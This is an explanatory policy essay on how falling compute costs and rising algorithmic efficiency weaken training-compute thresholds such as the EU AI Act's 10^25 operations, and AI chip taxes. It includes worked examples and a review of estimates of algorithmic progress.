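# How Algorithmic and Hardware Progress Weakens Training-Compute Thresholds and AI Chip Taxes

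## The two instruments and the progress that weakens them

Training-compute thresholds and AI chip taxes are two instruments for restraining the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which training a model brings legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting it to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A chip tax is a charge on the specialised processors that carry out the operations. Supporters who want to slow AI development hope the tax will make large training runs more expensive, and therefore fewer or smaller.

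Training-compute thresholds and AI chip taxes both apply to what goes into a model rather than to what the model can do. Over time, a given ability takes fewer operations and less money to produce, because researchers keep finding training methods that need fewer operations and chipmakers keep selling more operations per dollar. A threshold or tax rate set in law therefore has a different effect a few years later, even if the law stays the same.

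### Counting training compute

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts bit by bit as the computer works through the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

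For language models there is a rule of thumb: training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction about a token, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct each parameter. So a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text takes

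6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations.

About 320 A100s running at top speed could do that much computation in a week. In practice it would take many more, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 160 times as high. A developer would reach it by training a model with, say, 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

Sources disagree about what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run, while a recital of the AI Act also counts the fine-tuning that follows. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute of the models Heim and Koessler looked at, but by estimates they cite, improvements after pre-training can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

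Lawmakers use operation counts because operations are easy to count and danger can't be measured directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. A developer knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model's design. The count is also hard to cheat on in the short run, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a worse model. A capability test is easier to cheat on, because a developer can train the model to do badly on it. A compute threshold also keeps small firms out of the law's reach, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the compute for a run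 of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

Compute's connection with danger is looser. More training compute predictably lowers a model's error on test data, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each step is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and would use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for proper testing. Some models fall below any plausible threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and related models might help in designing biological weapons.

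### Raising the price of compute

Like a training-compute threshold, a chip tax relies on AI chips being physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes computing power easier for governments to find, measure and withhold than the other ingredients of AI. It also gives a tax authority a physical item to tax.

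The economic argument for taxing AI chips follows Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that a tax should make producers pay for harms they impose on others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this idea to the catastrophic risks that AI companies' race creates for everyone else, which the companies do not bear. On one of his closing slides, he asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the main kind of AI chip, and spend the revenue on safety, but he gives no rate or schedule. Much of the public argument, however, is about jobs. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer for the future of*, which opposes the tax, describes one group of supporters as hoping to slow job losses by making computing more expensive.

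When compute is taxed, a company training a frontier model on a fixed budget can buy fewer chips or rent fewer hours on them, so the model gets fewer operations. If a tax raised the full cost of compute by 20 percent, the same budget would buy 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, of the operations. A 20 percent tax on chips alone would reduce operations by less, because electricity and buildings also cost money, and by less still if the chipmaker cut its price to absorb part of the tax. The company could also increase its budget to cover the tax. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. Jones's suggested tax is meant both to slow AI somewhat and to raise some revenue.

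Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, think that a tax on inputs suits harms that arise from the training of a large model as such, and that a tax on purchases suits harms that grow with use. They also distinguish a per-unit tax, a fixed amount for each unit of something, from a percentage tax, which economists call ad valorem. With chips the unit needs care, because it can be the chip or the chip's performance. Suppose that a chip costs 30,000 dollars and runs at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, and that a government sets each kind of tax so that it comes to 6,000 dollars on this chip. The amounts separate as soon as the chips improve:

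| Chip | $6,000 per chip | $6 per trillion FLOP/s | 20% of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $30,000, 2,000 trillion FLOP/s | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $15,000, 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |

With the faster chip, the per-chip tax falls by half per operation. The tax on performance stays the same per operation, so it becomes a larger share of the price per operation as that price falls. The percentage tax stays the same share of the price, so it falls in dollars per operation.

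Proposals for a tax on performance are hard to find. The closest idea is a tax on operations, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions as an option. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing a model's output tokens, objects that if a company's model came to need half the operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens, the company would pay half the tax for the same work. Better algorithms would therefore lower the tax on the same work even if operations were measured perfectly.

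### Spending, hardware and algorithms

One equation holds the moving parts together:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the number of dollars that go into compute for a training run, and hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Their product is training compute, the quantity a threshold refers to. Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier set to 1 in a base year. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the multiplier rises from 1 to 3. Effective compute is training compute times algorithmic efficiency, or the number of operations a developer would have needed with base-year methods to get an equally good model.

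*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses the same relation more generally, with one function that converts dollars into operations and another that converts operations into performance. Simple multiplication assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a huge one. This assumption may not hold, but it keeps the arithmetic manageable.

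A training-compute threshold applies to the product of the first two factors, spending and operations per dollar, and leaves out the third, algorithmic efficiency. A developer can therefore triple its effective compute through better algorithms without getting any closer to the threshold. A threshold in dollars, such as the cost half of SB 1047's test, applies only to spending. A chip tax reduces the second factor, because a dollar buys fewer operations when part of it pays the tax. Neither instrument acts directly on algorithmic efficiency, though a tax may speed up its improvement. Faivre and Cen list switching to more compute-efficient algorithms among the ways a developer would respond to a tax.

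The equation does not include inference, the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it. A model that computes for longer on each question can give better answers without extra training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference.

For worked examples two round rates will do: hardware price-performance grows 1.4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times a year. The first fits the doubling about every two years that Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. The second is a convenient figure for language models, where measurements vary a good deal. Together they make a given capability 4.2 times cheaper each year. Starting from Heim and Koessler's 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations, this gives:

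| Year | Operations for the original capability | Cost of that capability | Operations that $70 million buys | Effective compute from $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $16.7 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4.0 million | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $0.9 million | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^27 |

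As the cost in the third column falls, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They cite an image classifier that cost over 1,000 dollars to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. The last column shows the performance effect, by which the same budget buys a better model each year. Because both effects come from the same progress, gaining an old capability does not by itself let small firms catch up with the leaders, whose models have improved in the meantime.

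Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest spenders and reach others later. The leaders also increase their budgets and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens their lead. A ceiling on useful performance would narrow it, since the leaders would gain little from further progress while everyone else kept catching up. If a leader publishes a model's parameters, others get the capability at once without paying for the training.

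### Two aims, and two kinds of erosion

A training-compute threshold should fall over time if the law aims to cover every model that reaches a set level of capability, no matter who trains it or when (a fixed-danger aim). It should rise if the law aims to cover only the most capable models of the day (a frontier-relative aim).

A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger has to fall as the access effect reduces the compute needed to reach that level. If 10^26 operations mark the danger level in year 0, the threshold has to be 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. Heim and Koessler treat this rate of decline as an upper limit. The threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself or regulators learn that models at that level are safer than they feared. Cheaper hardware lets more people pay for 10^26 operations, but it is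 no reason to lower the threshold, because those operations produce the same model whatever they cost.

A threshold with the frontier-relative aim has to rise instead, because training compute for the largest models keeps growing. It had grown about fourfold a year since 2010 when Heim and Koessler wrote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. A fixed threshold would cover many more models over time. About 30 public models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They estimated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. Their database holds only notable models, so the true counts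 are probably higher.

A static threshold can therefore erode in two ways. It serves the fixed-danger aim less well as dangerous models fall below it, and the frontier-relative aim less well as more ordinary models exceed it. Both can happen in the same year, and moving the threshold to fix one problem makes the other worse. The ideal thresholds for the two aims also diverge quickly. If both start at 10^26, then after two years the fixed-danger threshold should be at 1.1 × 10^25 and the frontier-relative threshold at 1.6 × 10^27, more than a hundred times higher.

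The same distinction applies to chip taxes. A 20 percent tax on the whole cost of compute raises that cost by a fifth every year, which is enough if the goal is to hold the leaders back by a constant proportion. It does much less to keep a particular dangerous capability expensive. Even with the tax, the cost of the capability in the table falls from 84 million dollars in year 0 to 20 million in year 1.

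## How fast a given capability gets cheaper

The worked examples above assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That is close to the best-known measurement for language models, but other estimates range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. How fast a threshold must fall to track a fixed level of danger depends heavily on which estimate is right. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years if efficiency triples each year, but in seven months if it grows 60-fold.

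### From image classifiers to language models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less training compute, a factor of 1.7 a year. They compared this with Katja Grace's 2013 survey of older fields such as chess programs and physics simulations, where better algorithms had contributed roughly half as much as better hardware, and sometimes as much. Grace thought her figures were optimistic because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast.

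Image classification may have advanced faster than AlexNet suggests. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, attributed about 45 percent of the progress to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

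The standard reference for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Few developers had trained models to exactly the same level of performance, so comparing only models that matched would have left little data. They instead took a few hundred language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model that relates how well each one predicts text to its size, training data and date. They counted any improvement not explained by size or data as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3, and about 22,000 times over the whole period.

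The rounded figure of 3 times a year has become standard, but it is very uncertain. With updated data, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since criticized it. In the study's statistical model, efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls that assumption clearly false. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, or the least, the estimate is biased. He concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's.

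Developers' methods differ a lot in efficiency at any one time. In September 2026 the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with openly published parameters, using about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly half a million dollars. If efficiency triples each year, a factor of 50 is about three and a half years of progress. A regulator who lowers a threshold at that average rate would still be years behind a developer like Magic.

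### Catching up with an old capability

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the reduction in the compute needed for a given capability since the first developer reached it. Frontier progress is the capability that better methods add to the most capable models, beyond what more compute adds. Frontier progress is hard to measure because it requires a comparison nobody has run, such as training a model with 2012 methods and 2025 amounts of compute. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

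Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For each score level, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. In the median of these lines, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In an average weighted by his own judgement, it falls 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

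The slopes of the lines range from 2 times a year to about 30,000. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Within about a week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the same score level with far less, but that difference didn't come from a tenfold improvement in training methods discovered that week. The line is still steep without Grok 3, but it rests on few models. Leaving out that score level lowers Scher's average from 57 times a year to about 25. Scher's own estimate is also lower, at 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

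The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it costs more to run. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used at inference instead, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count.

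A commenter on Scher's post objected to this and pointed out that newer developers tune their models to the benchmarks more heavily. Scher replied that inference usually costs little compared with what a criminal could spend, and cited a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Still, the commenter agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up, and his forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a 13-fold fall, compared with 20-fold for Scher's.

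Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold with the fixed-danger aim, because it describes when the next developer can build a model with the dangerous capability. The older figure of 3 covers only pre-training, not later improvements to a model, so it is probably too low for this purpose, even if 60 is too high.

Ho collected the main estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year. Four of them have central values from 3 to 16 times or more, and their intervals together range from about 1 to several hundred. Comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b requires fewer assumptions. Both took about the same training compute, but the later model does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including the part after pre-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval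 from 2 to 50. He adds that the guess might change from day to day.

### What better data and distillation contribute

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. That looks odd, because the two designs are fairly similar. Ho doubts that design changes could explain a gain that large, and thinks much of it comes from the training data.

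Millidge (2025) argued earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on whatever the internet contained, but they now pay for filtered, purpose-written and machine-generated text. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, and he thinks most of it came from the large AI developers.

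In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

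This experiment was small, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also warn that the 3.7 figure doesn't capture the full value of research on model design. Much of that research made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down.

If the gains come from data, they also depend on which tasks developers choose to train for. Millidge suspects, for example, that the older model Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does. The training compute needed for a dangerous skill might therefore fall more slowly than the benchmarks suggest if developers avoid the relevant data, or just as fast if the skill draws on the science and programming that they all train for.

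Distillation can produce much larger savings. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities at about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of training compute normally leave out the teacher's share, so the student looks 30 times more efficient.

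Distillation helps developers catch up but does little for frontier progress, because the strong teacher model has to exist first. A 2025 paper that Ho co-wrote therefore left distilled models out of its main analysis, which estimated progress at 6 times a year. Scher included them because developers who want to catch up will use whatever strong models they can access. Scher's choice seems right for a threshold on the student model's own training run, because a distilled model may stay well below the EU's 10^25 operations however much compute its teacher took. But catch-up would then be slower if the owners of the strongest models kept others from collecting their outputs, since the next developer would need more compute.

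### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They started with a small modern language model, replaced one improvement at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, the error in predicting text. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer design that replaced it after 2017, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining gains from different papers this way exaggerates the total. After including estimates from other studies for better data and a few things they hadn't tested,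 they reached a total gain of about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the older estimate.

They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes. The more compute the models used, the bigger the Transformer's advantage became. By Ho's reading of the experiment, it was a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The reason is a difference in the slope of the two scaling laws. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls with compute C as a × C^(−α) for the old method and as b × C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives the factor by which the new method cuts the compute:

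saving = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When the slopes α and β are equal, C drops out and the new method saves the same share of compute in runs of every size. When β is larger than α, as it was for the Transformer, that share grows with the size of the run.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving in compute from the change of design alone. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds a factor of 3.7 and, like the change of design, matters more in large runs. Together with all other improvements, the saving is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. Better data might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000.

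This is a problem for the effective-compute equation because it applies one efficiency multiplier to runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual form of the equation is wrong for this reason. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough compute to use them.

It also makes the yearly rate depend on which design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger models with this design appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when measured against the LSTM, but only a single twofold gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies probably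 compare their methods every few months, in which case their own figures, which are mostly secret, contain little of this illusion.

Algorithmic progress appears to have been slow for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed at 10^16 operations by only a factor of 20 in ten years, less than the factor of 32 they credit to hardware under Moore's law. Gundlach's later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates gains of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

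But "small" here means around 10^16 operations, which one A100 running at top speed performs in about half a minute. A company that uses 10^23 or 10^24 operations to train a model has little computing power compared with the leaders, but its runs are large on this scale, so it gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. Better data may help it even more than it helps the leaders. So even with scale-dependence, models trained with somewhat less than 10^25 operations can still undermine a threshold set there. Scale-dependence does suggest that the compute needed for a capability will fall more slowly as the capability moves into smaller runs, because each further improvement of this kind will save less.

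Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that if efficiency gains need ever larger runs, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A chip tax or compute cap would then have an indirect effect as well as its direct one. There is little evidence for this so far. Their LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude, and a modest error in the slope would change them a lot. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

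### The price of running a model

Prices provide a check that doesn't rely on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins from distorting prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure as 3.22 on one hard science benchmark, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

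Estimates based on inference prices are much higher, with the price of a fixed capability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those declines combine the effects of better algorithms, cheaper chips, changes in profit margins and a tradeoff between training and inference compute. A developer can train a small model for much longer than its size would normally justify, so that it matches a larger model but costs less to run. By one estimate, cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Inference can therefore get cheaper while training compute goes up.

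The same trade can make catch-up look like algorithmic progress. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than would be best if only training compute mattered. These models therefore use more training compute than their capabilities require, so a later developer who cares less about running costs can match them with less compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known estimates of the halving time agree well. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months, and *The Price of Progress* implies 7.5 months. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the first estimate comes from text prediction, the second is a guess, and the third comes from the price of running finished models.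 Although old capabilities get cheaper, *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Almost all these estimates rest on models from before 2026. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that suggest a change of pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that all developers use it as a common measure. Loss is the average surprise of a model at the next token:

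loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, comparing their loss on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had held out of training. METR fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

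This doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more operations. With the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 19 percent. OpenAI could get that reduction from ten times the operations with unchanged methods, from the same operations with methods ten times as efficient, or from twice the operations and a fivefold gain in efficiency. To distinguish these cases, one would need the number of operations used to train each model as well as the curve of loss against time.

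In an anonymous LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a delayed jump and should flatten once OpenAI has used up this backlog. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it's true.

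The flat part of the curve fits that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously over that period, but nearly all of the improvement came from training after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. The loss curve therefore understates progress from 2023 to 2025 and exaggerates how much overall progress sped up in 2026.

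Some people doubt the measurement too. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss, though a change that early can't by itself have produced a break in 2026. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. Kaplan, who released it, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

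Still, the record is good evidence that effective compute at one leading developer grew much faster in 2026 than before. Some of that growth probably came from better methods, so a rate measured on models up to 2025 may be too low for 2026. Pachocki expects AI systems to help find better training algorithms, and a burst of discoveries could come as early as 2027. If that happens, a threshold that falls by a fixed percentage each year will fall too slowly.

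### What a dollar buys

The dollar cost of a capability also depends on hardware price-performance. For a company that rents its chips,

operations per dollar = chip speed × share of that speed in actual use × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

with the speed in FLOP/s. Take a chip with a top speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s that a developer keeps 40 percent busy and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. If a new chip is twice as fast and rents for $2.80, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many.

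The growth of 1.4 times a year in the worked examples is a long-run average, and it matches Gundlach and colleagues' 32-fold gain in ten years under Moore's law. In a single year, demand can exceed the supply of chips or the memory that goes into them, and prices then rise. If the rent on the $2 chip rose to $2.80 and no faster chip was available, a dollar would buy 29 percent fewer operations, which would undo one average year of hardware progress.

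The world's total computing capacity can grow without a given capability getting cheaper, so its growth can be a misleading measure of falling costs. If companies spend four times as much on chips at an unchanged price per operation, they add four times as much capacity, but a training run of the same size costs what it did before. Capacity can even grow quickly during a chip shortage, because the buyers whose demand causes the shortage are also adding capacity.

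Rising chip prices slow the fall in a capability's cost but don't necessarily stop it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability still becomes 2.1 times cheaper over a year in which the price of an operation rises 40 percent, compared with 4.2 times in an average year. The price of an operation would have to more than triple within the year to make the capability more expensive. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, a rise of just over 60 percent would be enough. Chip prices don't affect a training-compute threshold, but they do matter for a threshold set in dollars and for how much delay a chip tax can cause.

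### How long a tenfold fall takes

If something falls by a factor g each year, it takes 12 ÷ log10(g) months to fall tenfold. For compute, g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and for cost, it is that factor multiplied by the yearly growth factor in operations per dollar. The low row below uses Gundlach's estimate with data and model size held fixed, the middle row uses the rounded figure from Ho and colleagues, the high row uses Ho's 2026 guess, and the last row uses Scher's headline figure. For catching up with an existing capability, the evidence favours a rate between the middle and high rows, probably nearer the high one. The right-hand column assumes a long shortage in which each operation costs 20 percent more every year.

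| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Compute falls tenfold in | Cost falls tenfold in, if a dollar buys 1.4 times more each year | Cost falls tenfold in, if operations cost 20% more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1.6 times a year | 59 months | 34 months | 96 months |
| Middle: 3 times a year | 25 months | 19 months | 30 months |
| High: 10 times a year | 12 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Scher's headline: 60 times a year | 7 months | 6 months | 7 months |

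## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold, at the time of the agreement would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in December 2026. At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, it would take 10^22. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have passed 10^26. Both trends weaken the threshold, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to change it.

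### From an operation count to legal duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

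The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to prove them with tests. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies to such a model.

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Act's recitals, a provider is expected to know this before it has finished the model, because large training runs take a lot of planning, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who include Heim, wrote *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think a developer is usually sure, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that it will cross the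 threshold. The Commission can therefore hear of a model before the model can be tested.

The company can then contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model doesn't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer whose poor methods produced a weak model from its 1.4 × 10^25 operations might succeed. The Commission has to consider each model separately.

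The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria the Commission must consider under Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the amount of training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A model that scores well on benchmarks or has many users can therefore qualify even if it was trained with little compute.

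The Commission can also change the number. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months. In three months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 24 percent if efficiency triples each year, and by 44 percent if it grows tenfold. That delay is tolerable, and how fast the threshold moves depends mostly on when the Commission decides to act.

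### A threshold for the most advanced models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that met this definition two years ago can stop meeting it because better models have come out, even though it has not become any safer. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models.

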